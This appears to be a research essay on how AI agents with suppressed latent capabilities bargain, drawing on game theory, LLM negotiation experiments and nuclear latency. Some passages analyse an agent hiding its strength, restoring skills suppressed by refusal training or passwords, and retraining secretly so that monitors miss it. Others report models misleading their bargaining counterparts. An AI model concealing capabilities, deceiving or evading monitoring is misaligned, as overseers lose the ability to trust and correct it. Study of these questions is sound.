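Grossman and Milgrom each published a formal version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. It assumes sellers can prove true claims but not false ones. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) writes that buyers then expect any information a seller withholds to be unfavourable to the product.

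Suppose A's chance of winning a conflict is 0.4, 0.55 or 0.7, and B considers the three equally likely. Conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.2, so both want a deal. If they split the gain from a deal equally, A's share equals B's estimate of A's chance of winning.

If no agent proves anything, every agent gets 0.55. An agent with a chance of 0.7 can get 0.7 by proving it, so it does. B then knows that a silent agent's chance is either 0.4 or 0.55, so silent agents get 0.475. An agent with a chance of 0.55 now does better by proving that. Only the weakest agents stay silent, and they get 0.4. Economists call this unraveling. B learns how strong each agent is even though none of them has to disclose anything.

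The result depends on A getting some of the gain from a deal. If B instead makes a single final offer, it will offer an agent with a proven chance of 0.7 only the 0.5 that agent could expect from conflict anyway. The agent then has no reason to prove its strength. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses disclosure to a party that would use the information to offer the discloser the least it would accept. In that setting, unraveling need not happen, and a party may even be worse off with evidence it could disclose than with none.

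### What changes when the evidence is a set of weights

Showing weights exposes A's vulnerabilities as well as its skills. If B could use what it finds to reduce A's payoff by 0.2, the strongest agent would get 0.5 by showing its weights and 0.55 by staying silent, so all the agents would stay silent. If the loss is only 0.1, the strongest agent shows its weights, but the middle one doesn't, because it would get 0.45 by showing them and 0.475 by staying silent. B can then infer from silence only that A is not among the strongest.

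A may also not know what its weights contain. Suppose half of all agents have never tested themselves for suppressed skills. B can't tell an untested agent from one that knows it is weak, so silent agents get about 0.51, which benefits those that know they are weak. An untested agent could hand over its weights for B to test and get 0.55 on average, but it would keep them private if exposing them reduced its payoff by more than about 0.04. DiGiovanni and Clifton list both losses from disclosure and doubt about whether a party can disclose among the known reasons why unraveling fails.

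Even a complete proof of latent capability doesn't establish how easily the agent can realize it. In the earlier example where only a third of agents could retrain in time, B made its low offer even after a positive test. An agent that proves only that it has the skill therefore gains nothing and gives B a reason to repair its own software. A would also have to prove that it has the hardware, for instance by finishing a large computation that B chooses within an hour. If such proof is easy to give and A doesn't give it, B can infer that A lacks the hardware.

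### Feigning weakness

A strong agent may also prefer to look weak. In November 1950, American commanders in Korea estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, and they launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into the country, hiding them by day and marching them along mountain roads. Their counter-attack defeated the offensive. But China had wanted to deter the Americans from advancing, which its soldiers could not do while they were hidden.

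Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) explains why an agent might hide its strength, using a model in which the opponent decides, after talks fail, how hard to prepare for conflict. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that when B rejects A's demand, it can give up 0.1 to prepare, for instance by repairing its software and isolating its most important systems. Each side also loses 0.1 from the conflict itself.

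| A's type | A's chance of winning if B doesn't prepare | A's chance of winning if B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Preparing reduces B's payoff by 0.1, but in a conflict it gains B 0.25 against a strong A and 0.05 against a weak one. B therefore expects to gain overall only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above 25%. A strong A expects 0.6 from a conflict with an unprepared B and 0.35 from one with a prepared B. A wants to seem strong during the talks, so that B concedes more, but weak if the talks fail, so that B doesn't prepare.

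Suppose B initially believes there is a 40% chance that A is strong. In Slantchev's solution, a weak A demands 0.575. A strong A demands 0.65 half the time and copies the weak A's demand the other half. B accepts 0.575, because after hearing that demand it puts the chance of a strong A at exactly 25%. B rejects 0.65 a quarter of the time and, when it does, prepares. A strong A gets 0.575 on average from either demand, so it is willing to mix them. A weak A would average only 0.55 from the larger demand, so it doesn't bluff.

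B always accepts the modest demand in this example, so A never uses its hidden advantage. In other cases, a strong agent would do better fighting even a prepared opponent than accepting the terms it could get by looking weak. It then makes the modest demand only if the opponent might refuse and fight unprepared.

Feints become rarer when surprise matters more. If preparation cut a strong A's chance to 0.40 instead of 0.45, A would feign weakness in 37.5% of cases instead of 50%. B would have more to lose by being unprepared, so it would prepare on weaker evidence, and A would have less to gain by hiding.

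In Slantchev's model, a strong party can show its strength only by making a demand that risks war. If inspection let A prove its strength, and B then accepted the demand for 0.65, A would do better to prove its strength than to hide it. With these numbers, hiding is better only if A would still have more than a 25% chance of fighting a prepared B after proving its strength.

Suppressed capability is in some ways easy to hide. A's poor results are real, so A doesn't have to fake them as a sandbagging model would. Developers suppress dangerous skills for safety, so B can't treat the suppression as a sign of hostile intent. But because B knows that developers do this routinely, it should be less reassured by A's harmless behaviour.

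The main drawback is that surprise requires a skill that is ready when the conflict starts. The hidden Chinese army could fight at once, but A has to retrain first. If A waits until the talks fail, B also gets time to prepare. To avoid this, A would have to retrain secretly during the talks, which B might notice. A skill locked behind a password is much better for surprise because A can use it immediately. A skill suppressed by refusal training is the next best, since it takes little further training to restore. A skill that takes several days to relearn is poorly suited.

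### Disclosing only to a party that has committed itself

A strong agent might open its weights if it could first make sure that B would not misuse them. DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can make disclosure conditional in this way. Each party has private information and submits a device, such as a computer program, that reads the other parties' devices and determines whether to disclose the information and how to act.

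In the earlier case, B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong. Without disclosure, B offers 0.3, a strong A fights, and B gets 0.6 on average. Suppose instead that B's device commits it to give A 0.3 if the inspection shows that A is weak and 0.7 if it shows that A is strong, and not to exploit any flaw it finds in A. A's device lets B inspect A's weights only if B has made this commitment. B then gets 0.62 on average (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A strong A gets 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from conflict, and a weak A still gets 0.3, so the arrangement avoids conflict and leaves nobody worse off.

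DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices like these can support any achievable outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. That includes outcomes that waste no value. A party that departs from the agreed device learns nothing, and the others punish it. The secrecy is essential because a party that had already revealed its weak point would be exposed to the opponent it was trying to punish. Disclosure is also verifiable, so the terms don't have to make lying unprofitable. Without verifiable disclosure, private information can make a fully efficient deal impossible.

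The simplest version works only if every party uses exactly the agreed device, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also design a program that cooperates with any program that would cooperate with it. Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating unconditionally. A party can exploit this by cheating, but if the chance is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

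These results assume that commitments are binding and that each party can read the other's device. The parties must also agree on one of many efficient outcomes. B could equally have promised a strong A 0.6 or 0.65, and two agents that insist on different figures may still end up in conflict.

A party that lets another read the code for its strategy may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the two separate, so that the party can show the code without the private information. That is hard for a neural network that stores its negotiating behaviour and suppressed skills in the same weights.

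### Proving a chance of winning without the technology behind it

Ideally, A would prove that its chance of winning is 0.7 without showing how it would win. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of proving selected facts this way.

When an agent offers proof of a latent capability, the other party may ask the wrong questions and get proof that is valid but omits something it needs to know. For example, agent B might get proof that agent A can break into a set of test networks, but not ask whether A can do so before anyone notices.

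The proven fact may also be useful to the other side. During the Second World War, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. If A proves that its chance of winning is 0.7 rather than 0.4, B learns that its own defences have a serious hole and will look for it. If B finds and repairs the hole, A's chance falls back to 0.4, so A is safe only if B has committed to its offer beforehand.

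Stephenson and colleagues propose using trusted execution environments, secure hardware that runs programs on data while keeping the data secret. An inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into one. The inventor's agent reveals the whole invention, the investor's agent evaluates it, and they bargain over the price. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't. In the paper's model, an inventor who would otherwise reveal nothing reveals everything, as long as the hardware is secure enough for an invention of that value.

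A wants to keep its technology to itself even after a deal, so the environment should release only the estimate or the agreed division. B's agent could test a copy of A against a copy of B's network inside the environment, but B would have to trust the hardware with the layout of its defences.

The protection is also limited by how much the secret is worth. To guard against a corrupt hardware provider, Stephenson and colleagues split the secret among several providers, so that a minimum number would have to collude to steal it. Theft is unprofitable if the expected penalty outweighs each colluder's expected share of the secret's value. If three must collude and each has a 20% chance of being caught, their formula implies that the scheme protects a secret worth up to about 2.9 times the penalty. A skill that could decide a major conflict may be worth far more than any penalty a provider could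 pay. Their main result also assumes that the hardware has no exploitable flaws, which may be a poor assumption when the agent inside is good at breaking into computers.

Talking is a cruder way to disclose selectively, and language models are not very good at it. *SNEAK* (2026) tested whether models could send messages that help an intended recipient without giving too much away to others. Messages that were very useful to the recipient also tended to reveal a lot to others.

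### Retraining as a signal

A could also restore the skill openly and let B draw its own conclusions. States do something similar when they mobilise troops in a crisis. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation uses resources whatever happens and also raises the state's chance of winning if war breaks out, two effects that earlier models treated separately. Retraining likewise uses compute that A can't recover and makes A a stronger opponent.

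B can learn little about whether A has the skill from the expense of retraining alone. Suppose retraining reduces A's payoff by 0.05, and B raises its offer from 0.3 to 0.6 when it sees A retraining. An agent with no latent skill could run its processors for a day and end up with 0.55. The skilled and unskilled agents' payoffs differ only if B refuses to make the higher offer, in which case the skilled agent expects 0.6 from conflict and the unskilled agent expects 0.3. Leaving aside delay, B would have to refuse more than five times out of six to make the bluff unprofitable, so it would fight many strong agents.

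Bluffing also occurs in Slantchev's model, where a challenger has private information about how much it values a territory, not about how strong it is. In one of his numerical examples, 13% of the challengers that mobilise would back down if the defender resisted. The defender still concedes, because the other 87% would fight and mobilisation has made fighting them less attractive.

His second example, in which fighting does the challenger very little harm, shows how mobilisation can end in war. A challenger that values the territory below 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives up. One that values it at 0.55 or more mobilises so heavily that the defender concedes. One in between mobilises enough to fight but not enough to make the defender concede, so war follows. The chance of war is 19% overall and 30% once the challenger has mobilised. By analogy, an agent that restores its skill only partly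 may be strong enough to want to fight but too weak to make B concede.

Retraining has an advantage over mobilisation as a signal because A can demonstrate the result. Once the skill works, A can break into test networks that B has chosen, so B no longer has to estimate A's realization cost. This should persuade B far more than watching A's processors run. But a deal can no longer save the resources A spent on retraining, and A has given up any chance of surprise. B may also attack while A is still retraining.

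### How language-model agents bargain

Experiments show that today's models don't always handle private information as these theories predict. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and soap. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum. In some trials, one side knew both limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the likely range of the other side's limit.

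The informed side usually did worse, although theory predicts that it should capture most of the gain. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller was informed, the buyer got 70% of the gain and the seller 29%. The informed side tended to concede towards its uninformed opponent's ambitious opening offers. If A and B behaved like this, B might get better terms by not inspecting A.

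The informed agents were also dishonest. Another model scored their honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They mostly made misleading claims rather than outright lies. Their opponents were slightly too trusting, with average scores of 2.25 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 means evaluating claims critically.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model to maximise its profit, without rewarding deception. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the same model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it closed fewer deals and the total gain fell. Training agents to bargain hard may therefore make the agents' claims about themselves less reliable.

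More information doesn't always improve the outcome either. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models as buyers and sellers. In one condition, the agents knew only whether a profitable deal existed. In another, both knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. An equal split scored 1 and no deal scored 0. With six messages per negotiation, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

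When the agents knew each other's exact limits, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but whichever agent moved first took nearly everything. The increase partly supports the view that conflict comes from private information, but an agent that expects such a lopsided split has good reason not to open its weights. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information made some models demand so much that profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 realized 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%.

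How much an agent discloses also depends on its instructions. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents built on seven open-weight models revealed a private preference in 71% of cases without a confidentiality instruction, 29% with a moderate one and 1% with a strict one. If A stays silent, B may therefore be seeing the effect of the owner's prompt rather than a sign of A's strength.

These experiments concern prices, values and preferences, not fighting strength. A buyer's maximum price resembles a disagreement payoff, because both determine when a party should walk away. But a buyer who learns a seller's minimum price can't use it to attack the seller. Agents in these experiments also know their own limits exactly, while A may not know its latent skills. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies something closer to conflict, a game in which agents announce their intentions and can attack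 their neighbours. However, it defines deception as a gap between announced intentions and later actions, so it doesn't measure whether agents misrepresent their strength.

### Whether private information changes the remedies

Bargaining can fail even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) models this kind of failure. Two agents can commit in advance to procedures for making demands, and conflict follows if they lock in incompatible demands. Suppose both know that A's chance of winning is 0.7, and that any share for A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than conflict. If A has committed to taking 0.8 and B to keeping 0.4, they fight anyway.

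The model assumes no private information. DiGiovanni expects real AI systems to have some, but doubts that it would qualitatively change which interventions against conflict look most promising. His example of a promising intervention is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that should leave no party worse off however the bargaining goes. For instance, an agent might adopt a harmless surrogate goal, so that opponents threaten that goal instead of something its owner cares about. Such a change could help whether a conflict comes from stubborn demands or misjudged strength.

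Leaving out private information is a reasonable way to simplify a first model, and DiGiovanni says that none of his assumptions is trivial. But a model without private information can't show how useful better weight inspection or secure hardware for disclosure would be, since both exist to reveal what one side doesn't know. So it can't show whether they deserve more or less effort than the interventions he favours. In earlier work, he and Clifton treat private information as an important source of conflict in its own right.

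Private information about strength could also change how well an intervention works. If an intervention only made conflict less destructive, smaller misjudgments of strength would be enough to prevent a deal, so there might be more conflicts, though each would do less harm. A safe Pareto improvement should avoid this by leaving the agents' demands as they would have been without it, but it is harder to check whether it does so when neither side knows the other's strength.

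## How revealing latent capability can provoke an attack

If A proves that it has a latent skill, B also learns that A will probably be stronger soon. The proof removes B's uncertainty, but it may give B a reason to attack first. This can happen even when both sides agree exactly on how strong A is now and how strong it will become.

Fearon explains such attacks as the result of a commitment problem. A would like to promise to keep to today's terms. But once it is stronger, it can get better terms by threatening conflict, so B has no reason to believe the promise. B attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, even if it doesn't expect A to attack later.

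In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, though he thinks it made Berlin much more willing to risk one. The theory also has some statistical support. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) estimated how leaders expected power to change, and found that other states were more likely to start a war against a state with better prospects of winning a future war.

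### When B does better to attack

A two-period version of Fearon's model shows how large the change in power has to be to provoke an attack. Suppose the computing capacity is worth 1 in each period, and A and B care about both periods equally. A's chance of winning a conflict is p₀ in the first period. Between the periods A retrains at no cost, and its chance rises to p₁. A conflict in the first period settles who gets the capacity in both, and each side incurs its cost of conflict, cA or cB, only once.

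If B attacks at once, it expects 2(1 − p₀) − cB. If B waits, the most A can give it today is the whole capacity, worth 1. In the second period A can get p₁ − cA by fighting and will not settle for less, so B gets at most 1 − (p₁ − cA). B therefore attacks if

2(1 − p₀) − cB > 1 + 1 − (p₁ − cA)

which simplifies to

p₁ − 2p₀ > cA + cB

The figures below assume that conflict costs each side 0.1.

| A's chance now | A's chance later | B's payoff from attacking | Most B can get by waiting |
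|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

In the first case, A can prevent an attack by conceding enough now. If B gets 0.7 now and 0.4 later, it does as well as it would by attacking, and A gets 0.9 in total instead of the 0.7 it expects from conflict.

In the second case B attacks, even though both would do better under a deal that gave A 0.2 in each period. A would get 0.4 in total instead of 0.3, and B would get 1.6 instead of 1.5. But A would no longer accept 0.2 in the second period, because it could then get 0.6 by fighting.

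The danger grows with the gap between what A can do now and what it could do after retraining. With these costs, B never attacks an A whose present chance is 0.4 or more, however much latent skill it has. If A's present chance is 0.1, B attacks when A's chance after retraining would exceed 0.4. Agents are therefore most at risk when training has made them weak without removing their skills.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. Bargaining breaks down if the amount one side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by avoiding conflict. In the second case, A could secure 0.3 by fighting now and 0.6 by fighting later. The increase of 0.3 is more than the 0.2 the two sides would save.

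The two-period condition understates the risk of attack in two ways. First, it assumes that B will get the best terms a stronger A would accept. If A can instead make a final demand in the second period, it will take 0.8 rather than 0.6, and B will attack whenever p₁ is more than twice p₀. Second, the condition assumes a short dispute. If the capacity lasts four periods and A is stronger from the second one on, B attacks even when A's present chance of winning is 0.4. B expects 2.3 from attacking and at most 2.0 from waiting, because A has only one period in which to compensate B for three worse ones.

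But conflict over a longer-lasting prize may also do more damage. In one of Powell's models, fighting destroys a fixed share of everything in dispute. If both sides care enough about the future, a 30-percentage-point rise in A's chance of winning leads to war when fighting would destroy less than about 23%.

### How inspection can end a peace

Suppose A's present chance of winning is 0.2 and neither side knows whether A's weights contain the skill. Both think it equally likely that A's chance will rise to 0.7 or stay at 0.2. If B waits, it can get up to 1 now, and then 0.4 if A has the skill or 0.9 if A doesn't. That comes to 1.65 on average, more than the 1.5 from attacking, so the two can reach a deal.

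If B inspects A first, it finds the skill half the time and then attacks. Each attack destroys 0.2, so the two agents together lose 0.1 on average from the inspection. Without inspecting, B would attack only if it thought A was more than 80% likely to have the skill.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds a similar effect in a model where states have to estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but models that assume states know their future power predict too many wars. Powell also describes a case in which learning more about an opponent led to war. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and fought once it became confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede.

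### Why power may shift quickly between AI systems

Goldstein argues that power shifts are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, for three reasons. AI performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems may help improve AI systems, so each improvement speeds up the next. He adds that fast shifts are more dangerous than slow ones, because the weakening side has less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an agreement.

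The first of these reasons matters less between A and B, since both can improve with more data and computing power. Latent capability more closely resembles a sudden jump. Nobody can plan an attack to forestall a jump they don't foresee, but inspection makes the jump foreseeable.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an AI system's right to improve itself and a human's right to switch it off. Fearon recounts that Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A and B have the same problem because A needs computing capacity to retrain.

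Such bargains don't have to end in conflict. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell discusses, the two sides never fight if each small concession changes the odds only slightly. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys a fifth of the value, conflict requires a concession that makes the odds jump by at least 0.25. Hardware could produce such a jump. If A's weights fill the memory of 20 processors, B might safely concede 15 but not 25.

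### Retraining is a choice

In the two-period case, A always retrains. But A could choose not to, unlike a state whose economy simply grows faster than its rival's. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts between states come from decisions to arm. If a rival is certain to see that decision, the threat of attack deters the state from arming, and peace holds. But a state that can arm unnoticed may be tempted to do so, and its rival may attack on suspicion.

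Suppose B lets A have 0.2 in each period as long as A doesn't retrain. If A retrains and B finds out in time to attack at once, A gets 0.3 from the conflict. If B doesn't find out, A gets 0.2 now and 0.6 later. Keeping to the deal gives A 0.4 in total, so A will do so only if B has at least an 80% chance of catching it.

States usually need years and large facilities to arm, while A may need an hour and a few examples. B might easily miss such retraining, so the threat of attack deters it less than it deters most military programmes.

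A higher realization cost can remove B's reason to attack by making retraining unattractive to A. With a present chance of 0.2, A gains 0.5 in the second period by retraining, so a cost above 0.5 would deter it. But a cost too low to deter A doesn't reassure B at all, because A will already have spent the resources by the second period and will demand 0.6 regardless of how much they were worth.

Slower retraining can also either raise or lower the risk of an attack. If retraining takes weeks, B has time to attack before A is ready, but it could use that time to repair its software instead. If retraining takes minutes, B can't respond to what an inspection reveals, and the two have to bargain over the new odds. An attack is most likely when retraining takes few enough resources that A wants to do it, but enough time that B can stop it.

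### Reasons B might hold back

The commitment problem arises only if nobody can enforce a long-term deal. If A and B act for firms in the same country, a court can hold A's firm to a contract no matter how strong A becomes. B has no such protection if A belongs to a hostile state or is acting outside its developer's control.

B can also lower p₁ by repairing the flaw A would exploit, which may take far fewer resources than a conflict. This option makes an attack less likely when A's skill depends on one flaw than when A is good at finding new flaws.

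Fearon doubts that AI will give nuclear powers good reason to attack each other. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AGI is unlikely to let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every nuclear weapon. In the condition above, the threat of retaliation makes cA + cB so large that hardly any power shift could exceed it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's 1995 paper to argue instead that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. For such a war between nuclear powers to be rational, the expected power shift would have to outweigh the nuclear damage. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that leaders act on their beliefs about the technology, which may be wrong.

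Fearon also suggests that hacking could make attacks slightly less likely, because neither side can be sure that its own systems will work. This reasoning applies well to B, because B would be attacking an agent whose hidden skill is breaking into computers.

A threatened side can also make a limited response instead of attacking. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a weakening state that doesn't know whether a rising state's goals conflict with its own. In the model, containment short of war makes the rising state's cooperation a more believable sign of good intentions, which can prevent an attack even when the power shift is large. Containment is less helpful to A and B because they already know that they want the same computing capacity.

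### What A could do about it

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) shows that power shifts never lead to war in a model where fully informed states can negotiate over the sources of their power. States sometimes do this by creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. If they fight, such negotiations must have been impossible or too burdensome. For A and B, the main obstacle is the limit on what B can verify.

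A could remove some or all of the skill. With a present chance of 0.2, A only has to lower its later chance from 0.7 to 0.6 for a deal to be possible. B would have to verify that a little training won't restore the skill, which few removal methods can guarantee. B would also have to verify that A's firm hasn't kept the old weights, which is probably harder.

The two sides could instead limit training compute. B would then need to know what A's firm does with its processors. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, suggests accounting for computing power until the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute", is acceptably small. *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes a ban on compute-intensive AI research that declarations and physical inspections could enforce without revealing anyone's algorithms.

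These checks work better for large training runs than for elicitation. Undoing refusal training takes so little computation that the acceptable amount of dark compute would have to be close to zero. Limits on compute could stop A from learning a skill that takes months of training, but probably not from recovering one it already has.

If A compensates B in advance, B doesn't have to trust a promise. When A's present chance is 0.2, B would get 0.1 less than it could by attacking, even if it received all of today's capacity. If A added between 0.1 and 0.3 in money, neither side would do worse than in a conflict. B would need a good estimate of p₁ to know how much to ask for, and it would have to verify that A couldn't take the money back, which is a real concern if A can break into computers. A could also compensate B with the processors A needs for retraining, which would weaken A.

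Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. Suppose A's chance of winning rises in steps from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7, one step every half-period. After the first half-period, the remaining capacity is worth 1.5, and A could get 0.425 by fighting. B can therefore get up to 0.5 now and 1.075 later, a total of 1.575, which is more than the 1.5 it would get by attacking. B would have to test A at every stage and verify that A's firm wasn't hiding a more advanced version. It is hard to guarantee that a latent skill will return gradually, since a single example might restore most of it. A would also have to keep to the schedule, which is another promise B may not believe.

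AI systems might be able to make such promises believable. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton mentions that two systems could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement. But they may not have time to design one during a rivalry. If A stores its commitments in its weights, B would also need to verify that they will survive the retraining that makes A stronger.

### When partial transparency makes things worse

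Clifton warns that small improvements in agents' ability to disclose information and make commitments could worsen conflict, even if perfect abilities would prevent it. In Clifton's example, which concerns commitments, agents that can make more credible threats may make them more often and do more damage overall. The evidence is internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, so it is hard to judge how general the effect is.

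Better disclosure could also provoke an attack, as in the inspection example. B learns that A has the skill but can't stop A from using it, so B attacks. If B could also detect retraining at least 80% of the time, A would do better to leave the skill suppressed, and B would have no reason to attack. A should therefore be reluctant to open its weights until B can monitor the hardware that A would use for retraining.

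Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues' volume that verifying limits on AI would expose a state's military and economic secrets because AI's civilian and military uses are so closely integrated. For similar reasons, agents' owners may refuse the monitoring that would make it safe to show their weights.

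## What near-nuclear states show about unrealized strength

States that could build a nuclear weapon but haven't are a well-studied case of bargaining with unrealized strength. Political scientists call this capacity nuclear latency. Like A, such a state could soon become much stronger, but only by spending resources and time, and a rival might attack in the meantime.

The hardest part of building a nuclear bomb is making the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes. A state can make it by enriching uranium, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) counts 33 countries that have developed one of these technologies since the 1940s. Lodgaard, who reviewed the book, notes that 13 of them produced only laboratory amounts, ten could make enough for at least one bomb,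 and ten built weapons.

### Three ways to gain from a bomb that doesn't exist

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of Fuhrmann's book, describes three ways latency can deter a rival. One is deterrence by proliferation, in which a state threatens to build nuclear weapons but does not threaten to use them. In 1961, Egypt's president Nasser declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. Such a threat implies a promise not to build the weapons if the rival holds back.

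In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb after a conflict starts and then use it. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Japan could make one within a year. China or North Korea might therefore hesitate to start a long war with Japan.

Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals being unable to rule out that a state already has a bomb. Such doubt did not stop the ground attack on Iraq in 1991. Before it began, the American commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might have a nuclear device. Iraq had begun a crash programme in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by the following April. American-led forces invaded in February, and the war was over four days later.

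Similarly, A could threaten to restore its suppressed skill and keep it, threaten to restore it during a conflict and use it, or leave B unsure whether A has already restored it.

### Why such threats often fail

Fuhrmann identifies three challenges for a state that relies on latency: punishment comes late, building a bomb is costly, and the attempt can provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. His three solutions are sensitive nuclear technology that rivals know about, high stakes, and restraint.

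Delay weakens a threat because a rival may not think that far ahead, may expect to stop the state before it finishes building a weapon, or may care less about later harm. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no state without nuclear weapons today could build one fast enough to deter such an attack. Having an enrichment or reprocessing plant shortens the delay considerably, since countries have taken ten years on average to produce significant amounts of fissile material. Building a plant also shows resolve, because it is expensive and may bring foreign pressure.

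A latent capability deters rivals only if they notice it. In the early 1980s, Belgium and Argentina would have needed about the same amount of time to build a nuclear bomb. Only Argentina had an active programme to make fissile material, and other states worried about an Argentine bomb but not a Belgian one.

Building a nuclear bomb is expensive, may bring sanctions and is hard to reverse. South Africa is the only country that has dismantled nuclear weapons it built itself. A rival will therefore doubt a country's threat to build a bomb unless the stakes are high. Japan, for example, could not have credibly made that threat when Russian military planes briefly entered its airspace in 2006.

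A near-nuclear state also risks provoking an attack. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann proposes that a state reduce this risk by complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, avoiding work that is useful only for weapons, or otherwise showing that it will not build a bomb unless threatened. But if rivals believe this, they stop suspecting that the state already has a bomb, which weakens deterrence by doubt.

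A more developed programme is harder to destroy. When Israel bombed a Syrian site in 2007, it believed Syria's entire programme was there. A larger programme has more sites, and a state can move or hide some of its equipment. An Iraqi scientist, for example, buried centrifuge components under a rose bush in his garden.

Scientists' knowledge also survives an air strike. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Fuhrmann says Iraq tried very hard to build a bomb over the next ten years. The Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed ended that effort.

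### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann tested the theory partly by checking whether rival states' votes at the United Nations became more alike after one of them gained the ability to make fissile material. He studied pairs of rivals from 1946 to 2010, using matching and weighting to find comparable pairs. He also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period, to remove the effect of any lasting difference between the groups.

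The rivals' positions became 8% to 12% more similar for at least six years if the newly latent state showed restraint, but 10% to 32% less similar if it was racing to build a bomb. In Fuhrmann's other tests, latent states that showed restraint had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. States racing to build a bomb deterred conflict less reliably and faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

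These results support the claim that restraint matters, but they don't show how much a state gains in a particular dispute. United Nations votes are only a distant measure of bargaining power. A general improvement in relations could also lead a state to show restraint and its rival to vote more like that state. Fuhrmann regards his statistics as secondary to his case studies because the statistics record what each state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. Even officials in the same government often disagreed about a rival's intentions. He also can't be certain he found every enrichment and reprocessing site.

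### Too little latency and too much

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, studies states that use latency to extract concessions from the United States. Such a state has to convince the United States that it will build a bomb if it gets nothing and that it won't if it gets what it wants. Moving closer to a bomb strengthens the threat but makes the promise harder to believe.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose B loses 0.3 if A retrains. B would concede at most 0.3 times the amount by which a deal reduces the chance that A retrains. The probabilities below are invented.

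| A's latent skill | Chance that A retrains without a deal | Chance that A retrains despite a deal | Most B would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 10% | 0% | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 70% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Almost ready | 95% | 80% | 0.045 |

B concedes little when A's skill is slight, because A's threat is weak, and also when the skill is almost ready, because A's promise is weak. Volpe finds that a state has the most leverage when it can produce fissile material but has not gone much further. He bases this on historical studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea.

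Japanese officials threatened to keep their civil nuclear programme unrestricted while they sought the return of Okinawa, which the United States handed back in 1972. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless it received energy assistance, and in 1994 the United States agreed to provide fuel oil and arrange for two reactors to be built. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, which shows why a promise of restraint may be hard to believe.

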